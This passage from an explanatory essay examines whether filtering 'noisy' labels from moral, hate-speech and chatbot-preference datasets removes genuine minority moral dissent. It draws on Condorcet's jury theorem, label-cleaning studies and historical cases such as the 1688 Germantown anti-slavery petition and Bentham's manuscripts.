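Slips are only part of the case for trusting a majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a group can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people choose between two answers, and that each independently has a chance $p$ of choosing the correct one. The majority is then right with probability

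$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If five raters are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Both effects are stronger in larger groups. With 101 raters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each rater is right 60 percent of the time, and about 2 percent if each is right 40 percent of the time.

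The same assumptions show how much a particular vote should count. If $a$ raters give one answer and $b$ give the other, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the first is correct are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a-b}.$$

For the disputed practice that 96 raters call wrong and four call acceptable, the exponent is the majority's margin, 92. If each rater has a 55 percent chance of being right, the odds are about 100 million to one that the majority is right, but if the chance is 45 percent, the odds are about 100 million to one that it is wrong. The conclusion therefore depends on whether people do better or worse than a coin flip on this question, which we cannot learn from the vote.

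Neither figure is believable, because both assume that raters vote independently, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one person's vote doesn't help predict anyone else's. Slips nearly meet this condition, since one rater's wrong click does not make another's more likely. Majority votes are therefore very good at removing them. Moral views are less independent, because people who grew up in the same society learned many of them from the same sources. If those sources were mistaken about a practice, most people will make the same mistake.

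Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, so misleading evidence misleads them all. An extra juror adds another interpretation of that evidence but no new evidence about the crime.

Suppose a society's upbringing guides raters well on four moral questions out of five. Each rater is right 90 percent of the time on those four and only 40 percent of the time on the fifth. Overall, each is right 80 percent of the time, as in the first example.

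| Number of raters | Majority is right, if raters are independent | Majority is right, if they share an upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Adding a few raters helps because they outvote each other's mistakes, but adding a great many does not, because the majority is then wrong on almost every question where the raters' shared guidance is bad.

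Those questions may not be identifiable from the size of the majority either. If good guidance led nine people in ten to the right answer and bad guidance led nine in ten to the wrong one, every question would split 90 to 10. The odds that the majority was right would stay at four to one whether there were a hundred raters or a million.

In this example, the raters are independent once their upbringing is fixed. But the theorem's competence premise then fails, because on one question in five each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) describes this tension between independence and competence as fundamental.

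The theorem also assumes that one of the two answers is objectively correct, so it does not apply to moral questions if, as some philosophers hold, they have no correct answers. If they do have correct answers, agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree have less in common. The main moral datasets draw heavily on Reddit, whose users are fairly similar, so 96 votes out of 100 there are weaker evidence than the same result from people with more varied backgrounds.

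### Models that outperform their labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea of weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. As Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) summarize it in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, a strong pretrained model that learns from a weaker model's labels can often outperform the weaker model. If this also holds when people supply the labels, a filter's model may be right more often than the rater it contradicts, and the low probability it assigns to a label would be some evidence that the label is wrong, not just unpopular.

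A strong model trained on a weak model's labels can avoid repeating the weak model's random errors. Suppose the weak model labels descriptions of thefts and calls a random fifth of them acceptable. Nothing in the descriptions predicts which ones, so the strong model learns that "wrong" is the most likely label for any theft, and its top answer is always correct. Now suppose the weak model labels every theft correctly except the theft of music files, which it always calls acceptable. The strong model can recognize those cases from the text, and it will learn the mistake if it fits the labels closely.

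How much a strong model gains from weak labels varies greatly. Researchers often report the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a strong model learned from a weaker teacher's labels, using two small models and a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the weak labels did not reduce its performance. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. AI agents running on the company's model Claude then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains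 vanished when the company tried the result in production.

The 0.97 shows that weak labels can contain nearly all the information a strong model needs, but not that the strong model corrected an error that people share. The denominator is calculated from labels treated as true, and in a dataset of chatbot preferences those labels are themselves judgments about which answer is better. If all of those judgments shared a bias, the biased answer would be counted as correct.

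Liu and colleagues studied errors that follow a pattern. A weak model that has seen cows mainly in pastures and camels mainly in deserts may rely on the background and mislabel a cow standing on sand. For a simplified kind of model, they proved that a strong model trained on the weak model's labels outperforms it given enough examples, provided that such unusual items are equally common in both models' training data. When the proportions differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear even with unlimited data. Tests on image collections, including Waterbirds, supported the theory.

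To remedy this, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, which is itself a form of cleaning, and this consistently improved results. So discarding doubtful examples can help even when a teacher's errors are concentrated on a minority of items. But the weak model in their theory learned from labels that were correct apart from random error. Its mistakes came from having too little data, not from people who had all taught it the same falsehood.

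Work from 2026 gives further reasons for caution. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still tend to fall short of those trained on true ones, and that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training when the new data differ from the data its teacher learned from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for linear models that a teacher's overall error rate can be a poor guide to its value. That value depends on which of the teacher's errors the student picks up, which unlabeled examples cannot reveal. A limited number of correct labels can reveal it if they cover the right kinds of cases, but no agreed set of such labels exists for disputed moral questions.

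More powerful models also appear to copy shared errors more closely. Northcutt and colleagues corrected test labels in their study of ten datasets, then compared image classifiers on the examples that had been mislabeled. The larger networks did better than the smaller ones when scored against the original labels, but worse against the corrected ones. They had learned the systematic mistakes in the data, as did the most accurate document classifier in Larson and Leach's review.

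A strong language model has an advantage over an image classifier because its earlier training included a great deal of text besides the labels. If that text contained good arguments against a view that all the raters hold, the model might not adopt that view, and its disagreement with them would be worth investigating. But much of the text comes from the same societies as the raters, and none of these experiments involved a moral question on which everyone who supplied labels was wrong.

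## What cleaning has removed from moral, hate-speech and preference data

Researchers have tried filters on real moral labels, hate-speech labels and preference pairs, and most report that cleaning helped. They usually judged this by how well a model trained on the cleaned data matched the majority, another model, or a test set that had gone through the same filter. A model can do better on any of these measures because the filter removed labeling mistakes, dissent, or both.

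### Two filters for moral foundations data

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tested two filters on three collections of text labeled for moral foundations: Hoover and colleagues' collection of tweets, 16,123 Reddit comments, and a set of news articles in which 557 people from across the United States had highlighted passages.

The first filter removes whole texts on which the labels vary a lot. It measures the variation by entropy:

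$$H(t_i) = -\sum_{j} P_{ij}\ln P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{l} c_{il}},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of raters who gave text $t_i$ the label $j$. Entropy is zero if every rater chose the same single label. One tweet says that Freddie Gray, who died in 2015 after Baltimore police arrested him, was unarmed and needed spinal surgery after the police beat him. Harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral" got two votes each, and authority and subversion got one each, for an entropy of 1.75.

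Raters could choose several labels for each tweet. If four raters all mark a tweet as both harm and cheating, its entropy is 0.69, the same as if two raters choose only harm and the other two choose only cheating. The filter can therefore discard a tweet because it raises two moral concerns, even when raters agree about it.

For the disputed practice in the earlier example, entropy is 0.17 when raters split 96 to 4 and 0.67 when they split 60 to 40. This filter would keep the four dissenting labels and delete the question that split 60 to 40, while confident learning's default rule does the reverse. Deleting a question also removes the majority's labels.

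Some of these deletions remove political disagreement. In another high-entropy tweet, the author is delighted that six officers have been arrested over Gray's death and asks who the thugs are now. Mokhberian and colleagues say the tweet's labels depend on whether the rater supports the police.

The second filter removes single labels and keeps the rest of the votes on a text. A language model turns each text into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each label on a text, let $a$ be the average distance to other texts with that label. Then find the average distance to the texts under each of the other labels, and let $b$ be the smallest of these. The silhouette coefficient is

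$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Suppose two raters read a tweet about a riot, and one labels it "authority" while the other labels it "harm". If the tweet's average distance is 1.2 from the "authority" texts and 1.0 from the "harm" texts, with all other labels farther away, "authority" scores −0.17 and "harm" scores 0.17. The filter removes the lowest scores first, so it would remove "authority" before "harm". Like the loss, the score does not depend on why the rater chose the label.

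### Testing on data that has already been cleaned

Mokhberian and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the remaining data to predict each text's majority label, with ties broken at random. Removing labels with low silhouette scores improved accuracy and macro F1 on all three collections. Removing high-entropy texts clearly helped on the tweets and helped a little on the Reddit comments, but did not help on the news passages. Removing the same share of the data at random did not help.

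These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers filtered each collection before splitting it into training and test sets, which removed disputed texts from the test as well. If a model gets 90 percent of 800 easy texts right and 50 percent of 200 disputed ones, its overall accuracy is 82 percent. With the disputed texts deleted from the test, the same model scores 90 percent. A comparison with random removal does not correct for this, because removing texts at random shrinks the training data by the same amount but leaves the test as hard as before.

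Breaking ties at random makes the effect stronger. If a text has two votes for harm and two for cheating, its official label is equally likely to be either, so no model can predict it more than half the time on average. Deleting such texts raises the highest score any model could reach.

Silhouette filtering can change the correct answers in a test set. If two raters label a text "purity" and one labels it "harm", the majority label is "purity". But if the filter removes both "purity" labels because similar texts are mostly labeled "harm", the correct answer becomes "harm".

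The weak result on news passages fits either explanation. Each news rater looked for only one moral foundation per article, so many passages have a single label and an entropy of zero, however hard they are to classify. Removing high-entropy passages therefore does little to clean the training data or make the test easier. The researchers could have separated the two effects by splitting the data first, filtering only the training set and testing on the full, unfiltered test set.

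They caution that their criteria might remove the labels of particular demographic groups, and suggest either discarding a weighted share from each group or prioritizing labels from minorities when deciding which to keep. They do not report which groups' labels the filters removed.

### High loss and minority opinion

Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, tested whether high-loss labels are minority judgments. They used the emotion labels in GoEmotions and 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that trained raters had labeled for hate speech. Their neural network has a separate output for each rater, which learns to predict that rater's labels. They then used Arazo and colleagues' two-curve method to sort the labels into a low-loss group and a high-loss group.

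They conclude that "higher loss is associated with minority opinions", and the difference does run in that direction. But it is small.

| | Hate speech | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels in the high-loss group | 45.4% | 48.3% |
| Low-loss labels that match the majority | 55.4% | 52.8% |
| High-loss labels that match the majority | 48.9% | 48.7% |

About half of the high-loss labels in both datasets agreed with the majority. By these figures, the low-loss group contained slightly more than half of all dissenting labels on hate speech. Deleting every high-loss label would remove nearly half the hate-speech data but reduce the share of dissenting labels only from 47.5 to 44.6 percent.

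Only about 52 percent of the labels on the Gab posts matched the majority, which seems too low. Each post had at least three raters, and when three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two must agree, so at least two thirds of the labels should match the majority. The comparison may cover only some of the raters, or it may use something other than a simple majority vote.

On the emotion data, the network also predicted individual raters' yes-or-no labels with only about 50 percent accuracy, no better than chance. The losses of a network that has learned so little are a poor guide to which labels are unusual, and a better network might separate minority opinions more sharply. The study is therefore weak evidence both that high loss indicates dissent and that the effect is small.

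Jinadu and Ding also varied the strength of the correction, which replaces part of a suspicious label with the network's guess. For each text, they measured how much the predictions varied across raters by multiplying the share of "yes" predictions by the share of "no" predictions. This product is 25 percent when the predictions split evenly and zero when they all agree.

| Strength of correction | Variety of predictions, hate speech | Variety of predictions, emotions |
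|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.38% | 17.74% |
| 0.5 | 13.59% | 17.53% |
| 1 | 13.01% | 17.46% |

If every text had the same split, the hate-speech figures would mean that the predicted minority shrank from about 17 percent to about 15 percent. The change on emotions is much smaller, from about 23.1 to 22.5 percent. These figures are averages of only two training runs, and the comparison includes no setting without correction, so it cannot show how much variety the weakest correction had already removed. Jinadu and Ding acknowledge that some correction of mistakes is necessary but will reduce the diversity of predictions.

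The dissenting label in this dataset is sometimes the more lenient one. One Gab post complains that "demented Satanist homosexuals" are harassing a Christian baker. The majority of raters labeled it hate, but one labeled it "not hate". Nobody asked that rater why, so the label could reflect a considered view about the post, a narrow reading of the word "hate" or a slip.

### Reversing the preferences that reward models reject

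The most extensive early work on cleaning preference pairs is by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They used about 170,000 pairs that Anthropic had collected to make its chatbot more helpful and less harmful. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, and for each pair they calculated the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer:

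$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\left[r_m(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_m(x_i,y_i^{-})\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the answer the rater preferred, $y_i^{-}$ the other answer and $r_m$ the score from the $m$th model.

In the standard model of preferences, when a pair's gap is $d$, the reward model gives the recorded preference a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a negative gap means a self-confidence below 50 percent. Ranking pairs by gap is the same as ranking them by loss, and flagging every pair with a negative gap is the same as applying the top-answer rule.

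About 25 percent of the pairs had a negative average gap, even though all ten models had trained on them. One example, about how to study for a test, had a gap of −5.86, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3 percent. At the other extreme, the rater preferred a refusal to a request for the singer Demi Lovato's home address, and the reward models scored the refusal 9.16 points higher. In a third pair, both answers to a request for a running routine were short questions to the user, and the gap was almost zero.

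Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data, sorted by gap. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on validation pairs. When the researchers reversed the recorded preferences in those tenths and trained again, accuracy rose substantially. They took this to confirm that the original labels had been wrong.

The result would look much the same if the labels were sincere. The researchers had selected the pairs that most contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained only on those pairs learns nearly the opposite pattern, so it does badly on typical validation pairs, and reversing the labels makes it do better. This would happen if the labels were slips, but also if they came from a minority who like blunt answers or mind profanity less than most people do.

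### What agreement with GPT-4 shows

As an outside check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each validation pair. GPT-4's choice matched the recorded preference in 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4 percent of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps.

The last figure shows that the reward models did not pick these pairs more or less at random, because GPT-4 would then have agreed with the labels about as often as it did elsewhere. It also suggests that in many of the pairs, most people would likely find one answer worse. GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for typical opinion because, when the researchers compared finished chatbots, its judgments matched those of human evaluators 91 percent of the time, and the evaluators matched one another 93 percent of the time.

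But checking labels against a stand-in for typical opinion flags sincere dissent as readily as mistakes. Suppose 95 percent of people prefer the first of two answers, but the rater who labeled the pair sincerely preferred the second. The reward models will give that label a negative gap, and GPT-4 will probably choose the first answer too. The 16.4 percent figure shows that the labels are unusual by the standards of both the reward models and GPT-4, which may share many of the same preferences.

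Wang and colleagues' validation results suggest that some of the low-gap labels were not random mistakes. They tested the finished reward models on three versions of the validation set: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. The models trained on corrected data were more stable and did better overall. But the models trained without the correction did best on the original labels, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to noise.

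Independent mistakes could not easily produce that advantage. A wrong click in the training data does not help a model predict someone else's wrong click in the validation data, so correcting such errors should improve accuracy on both sets of labels. If keeping the suspicious labels helps predict new labels from the same pool of raters, they probably contain a pattern those raters share. That pattern could be a minority preference or a common mistake, such as failing to notice false claims in an answer.

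This cleaning therefore looks successful when tested against GPT-4's labels, but slightly harmful when tested against what the raters said.

Wang and colleagues also found that cleaning improved chatbots more on prompts meant to draw out harmful answers than on ordinary requests for help. GPT-4 again judged the responses, using 100 prompts of each kind. The researchers suggest that the labels for harmful prompts may be noisier. Raters' moral views also matter most on those prompts, because raters must decide how much harm is acceptable.

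### People who relabeled the same data

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labeled this kind of data about 63 percent of the time. If random slips caused every disagreement, the researchers and the workers would each have to slip on about 24 percent of the pairs. Careful participants in the kidney study slipped less than 1 percent of the time on easy choices. Slips alone are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreements, many of which probably come from close calls and differences in taste.

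In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that three members of their lab relabeled 160 of Anthropic's pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Unlike the original raters, the relabelers could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Their majority verdict contradicted the original preference in 25 percent of the pairs and was "both are bad" in another 25 percent.

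The first figure happens to match the share of negative gaps that Wang and colleagues found. Some of these contradictions are clearly errors by the original rater. In one pair, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The rater preferred an answer that covered only board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

The second figure shows that many of the labels don't reflect a moral view. In one example, a user asks whether to rob a neighbor's house late at night, and both answers give practical advice. A rater who had to choose one of them was not approving of burglary, so a filter that removes this pair doesn't remove a dissenting opinion.

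Yeh and colleagues also sorted the pairs on which the three lab members disagreed with one another. They attributed 37 percent to different thresholds (such as how much harm is too much), 29 percent to different criteria, 28 percent to subjective questions (such as travel tips), 4 percent to bad answers on both sides and only 2 percent to mislabeling. The breakdown shows that even three colleagues who knew the dataset well often disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. It does not show how much of the whole dataset is mislabeled, because it leaves out the pairs in which the lab members jointly contradicted the original rater.

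### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li's benchmark provides the broadest evidence on whether cleaning improves chatbots. The table gives the average reward for several of the methods. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
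| Six reward models vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Six reward models vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Lowest reward gaps, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Lowest reward gaps, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

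Five of the methods came in two versions, one that removed suspicious pairs and one that flipped them. Removal earned the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in only three. On Anthropic's data, flipping the pairs with the lowest reward gaps, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did, produced a worse chatbot than no cleaning.

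To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the six reward models had flagged and 50 that they had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers were generic or invented, and neither deserved to be preferred. Flipping such a label replaces one arbitrary preference with another, while removing the pair also removes the bad prompt. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them introduced errors.

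This is good evidence that a lot of what the filter removes is worthless for training. The last row of the table also supports this. The method in that row doesn't use the recorded preferences. It keeps the 6,000 prompts that another model gives the most topic tags and discards the rest, which is more than 96 percent of the training pairs in Anthropic's data. The reward still rose from 6.001 to 6.720, so some of the benefit of cleaning doesn't come from finding wrong labels.

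The benchmark's two main measures sometimes give conflicting results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping labels after a vote cut the average reward roughly in half, yet GPT-4o rated the resulting chatbot's answers at least as good as the original's 55 percent of the time. UltraFeedback contains no human labels for a filter to remove, because GPT-4 scored all its answers.

Yeh and Li say that preference data has no ground truth, so their benchmark cannot measure how many bad pairs a method misses or how many good ones it removes. They also acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

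### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

Xu and colleagues cited *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) on the causes of disagreement. That study examined two datasets that keep each rater's judgment. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters preferred different answers in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting ties and slight preferences.

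The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
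| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement is not simple noise, and the table supports this. A rater who prefers a short answer about hot pot hasn't made a mistake. But the last row covers the chatbot's errors, such as invented facts, which raters may miss or weigh differently. The list has no category for wrong clicks or for raters who didn't read the answers, and both would be hard to detect from the text of a pair. The study therefore doesn't estimate how common such mistakes are.

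The table also doesn't suggest that most of the disagreement is moral. Length and formatting are the most common causes in HelpSteer2, and few of its disputes involve refusals. MultiPref has more disputes involving refusals. In one of its pairs, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that there are none, and the other lists some methods. A rater's choice between them could well express a view about how people should treat animals.

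Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models' scores barely reflect disagreement among raters. They trained one model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, and by 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. For all the standard reward models they tested, using smaller gaps to identify the pairs that divided raters worked no better than chance.

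A language model acting as judge had the same weakness. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs that divided raters and 73.1 percent of the pairs on which they agreed. Cleaning methods rely on reward models and judges of this kind. If these models score a minority's sincere preference as low as a labeling mistake, a filter cannot use the size of the score gap to tell the two apart.

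The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of chatbots, since the judges tend to favor one legitimate way of answering over others. To find the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark, they used a reward model that predicts a range of scores. On 21 of these prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the complying answer. Removing such prompts makes the test fairer to cautious chatbots, but the test then no longer measures how chatbots handle the most disputed requests.

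Some cleaning also happens before a dataset is published. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, leaves out pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. Anyone who filters the public version is cleaning data that has already lost much of its disagreement.

### How much of the removed material was moral dissent

None of these studies asked the original raters whether they meant the labels that a filter removed or changed, so the studies can't show how many of those labels were deliberate dissent. No study from 2026 appears to have counted them either. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, has a category for "post-hoc filtering as diversity-washing" but lists only seven papers under it.

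A filter's own estimates cannot replace such a count. When Larson and Leach ran Cleanlab on the scanned pages from tobacco litigation, it estimated that 2.0 to 6.0 percent of the test labels were wrong, depending on the model. Human reviewers found that 11.8 percent were wrong. Nobody has done such a review of a moral dataset.

The table of causes gives a rough idea of how much moral disagreement a filter could remove. In MultiPref, refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16 percent of the disagreements, or about 6 percent of all pairs. If every dispute about compliance or the wording of a refusal also counts as moral, and none of these categories overlap, the figure is about 16 percent of all pairs. For HelpSteer2 it is about 1 percent. These estimates rest on small samples, and they count pairs on which people disagreed, while a filter would flag only some of those pairs.

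The closest thing to a measurement from 2026 is in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, which trains reward models for particular cultural minorities. It keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's preference, because the other pairs teach the new model little. About a third to a half of the data remains. A filter that trusted the general model would do the opposite and delete roughly that third to half of the minority's preferences.

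The two large general reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref failed to match individual raters' preferences about 35 percent of the time, even though those raters were not selected for belonging to a minority. A loss of a third would therefore be ordinary, while a loss of half would suggest that the filter treats cultural minorities worse than other raters. This comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different datasets. Also, a preference that is particular to a culture need not be a moral one.

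Simulations can measure the loss exactly because the researcher decides what each group believes. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes one in which the minority supplied a quarter as many labels as the majority. As the two groups disagreed on more items, standard methods of combining votes still recovered the majority's view accurately but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. Even the method designed to keep the groups separate became less accurate on the minority's view as the simulated raters gave more careless answers. On some items, there were too few minority raters to tell real disagreement from spam.

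The experiments also left out the case that matters most here, which is removing labels from a collection like SCRUPLES, in which people say who is in the wrong. In the real datasets, the moral foundations raters reported which concerns they saw in a text, the Gab raters judged whether a post was hateful, and the preference raters compared chatbot answers.

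## Minority moral views that were later accepted, and those that were not

The loss from removing minority judgments from a dataset depends partly on how valuable such judgments have been in the past. Defenders of moral dissent usually cite the opponents of slavery and the campaigners for women's suffrage. A fair test also has to include dissenters whose views were never accepted, and reformers who won and later turned out to have done harm.

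### An objection to slavery in 1688

In April 1688 four Quakers from Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery and addressed it to other Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. Mueller, in *Early Protests*, calls it the first organized protest against slavery in the Americas.

The four began with a rule their readers already accepted, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, and applied it "making no difference of what generation, descent or colour they are." Europeans at sea were terrified that Turkish ships would capture them and sell them as slaves, and the four asked how it was any better for Christians to buy Africans. They compared buying a kidnapped person to buying stolen goods, and asked whether slaves had as much right to fight for their freedom as owners had to keep them, which was a difficult question for pacifists. They ended by asking anyone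 who thought Christians were free to buy and keep slaves to explain why.

The four signers of the 1688 Germantown petition against slavery never received the explanation they had asked for. Arch Street Meeting House's *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery* includes the replies. The local meeting found the matter too weighty and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting declined to give a judgment because the question affected so many other places. Arch Street Meeting House records that Philadelphia's yearly meeting prohibited slaveholding in 1776, 88 years after the petition, when all four signers were dead.

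The petitioners were a minority only among people who had a say in the meetings. Those people did not include the slaves, most of whom had come against their will.

### Bentham's unpublished manuscripts

Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay on sex between men, which English law then punished by hanging. In *Offences Against One's Self*, which Louis Crompton edited for publication in 1978, Bentham says he had tormented himself for years looking for a good enough reason for such severity. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on happiness, and on that basis he could find none. He argued that the act gives pleasure to willing partners and pain to nobody, that it gives other people no cause for alarm because only those who choose it take part, and that any example it sets leads others to something equally harmless.

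Bentham then took up the usual reasons for punishing sex between men. Montesquieu thought it weakened them, but Bentham pointed out that it was common among Greek and Roman soldiers, who were thought to be tougher than modern ones. Voltaire worried about the birth rate. Bentham replied that men need only a tiny part of their sexual energy to keep up the population, and that the objection applied far better to monks, who were celibate.

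Bentham returned to the subject of sex between men in 1814 and again published nothing. *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?* (Schofield, 2014) says he thought publishing would ruin his reputation. England was then hanging about two men a year for the offense. *200-year-old Text Sheds Light on Uganda's Homophobic Bill* (Live Science) reports that a note added to the manuscript folder in the 1930s reads "Would be prosecuted if published today." Parliament legalized sex between men in England and Wales, with restrictions, in 1967.

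The later manuscripts also defend infanticide. Bentham argued that an unmarried mother who faced disgrace, prostitution and an early death would do better to kill her newborn. He also extended his case for sexual liberty to sex with animals. Most people still reject both conclusions, though he reached them, like the rest of his case for sexual liberty, by weighing pleasure against pain. A reader persuaded by the manuscripts in 1820 could not have told from the method which of these views would later be accepted.

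### Votes for women

In 1867 John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed replacing the word "man" with "person" in a bill to extend the right to vote. The House of Commons rejected the change by 196 votes to 73. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, the United States did so nationally in 1920, and Britain did so on the same terms as men in 1928.

Opinion polls came too late to record most of the growth in support for women's suffrage, but Switzerland held two national referendums on it in which only men could vote. About 33 percent of voters supported it in 1959, and about 66 percent did in 1971.

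### Two kinds of marriage

Gallup's *Race Relations* has the longest record of a minority view becoming the majority view. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people and 94 percent disapproved. In the most recent poll, from July 2021, 94 percent approved and 4 percent disapproved. Gallup has changed the wording of the question since 1958, but that could hardly account for a 90-point shift. Some people who said they approved in 2021 may have been giving the answer they thought was expected.

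The Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, well before most Americans approved of such marriages. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval was 20 percent in 1968 and did not reach a majority until 1997.

Many people must have changed their minds, or at least their answers, because younger supporters replacing older opponents cannot explain the whole change. In 2021, 91 percent of people aged 50 and over approved. Those people were about 20 or older in 1991, when approval was only 64 percent among adults under 30, the most approving age group.

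U.S. support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, then fell to 65 percent in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose support fell from 55 to 37 percent.

### Mill's argument for hearing minorities

The classic case for listening to unpopular opinions is in chapter 2 of Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859. It has five main premises.

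1. An unpopular opinion may be true. People who want to silence it believe it is false, but individuals make mistakes, and so do whole societies.
2. If it is true, silencing it takes away everyone's chance to correct an error.
3. People are entitled to rely on a belief only if others have been free to challenge it and have failed to refute it.
4. An opinion that is false on the whole may still contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks.
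5. Even if the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it, and eventually what it means.

Mill concludes that people should be free to express an unpopular opinion whether or not it is correct.

The third premise answers the objection that governments and individuals have to act on their beliefs even though they might be wrong, so they may also suppress opinions they believe are false and dangerous. Mill agrees that people must act on their beliefs. But he distinguishes between trusting a belief because it has survived every challenge and trusting it in order to prevent challenges. This is why he claims that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility."

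James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and Mill's best-known Victorian critic, rejected that claim. He argued that someone can suppress an opinion because it does harm without being certain that it is false. Mill had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that whether an opinion is harmful is also a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as the opinion itself.

The fifth premise makes even false dissent valuable, because Mill thinks a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" without it. The free-speech group FIRE quotes him as saying that opponents are so useful that people should imagine them where none exist. The notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) object that this seems to make all of a person's beliefs dead dogmas unless they have considered every opinion, which is too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people understand a belief better if they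 have met the best objections to it. On this version, the objector has to give reasons. The Germantown petition gave slaveholders much more to answer than a bare vote against slavery would have.

None of Mill's premises implies that an unpopular opinion is probably right. He also rejected the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution, calling it a pleasant falsehood. *On Liberty* therefore gives a good argument for letting a minority speak, but no reason to count its votes more heavily than the majority's.

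### Views that stayed unpopular

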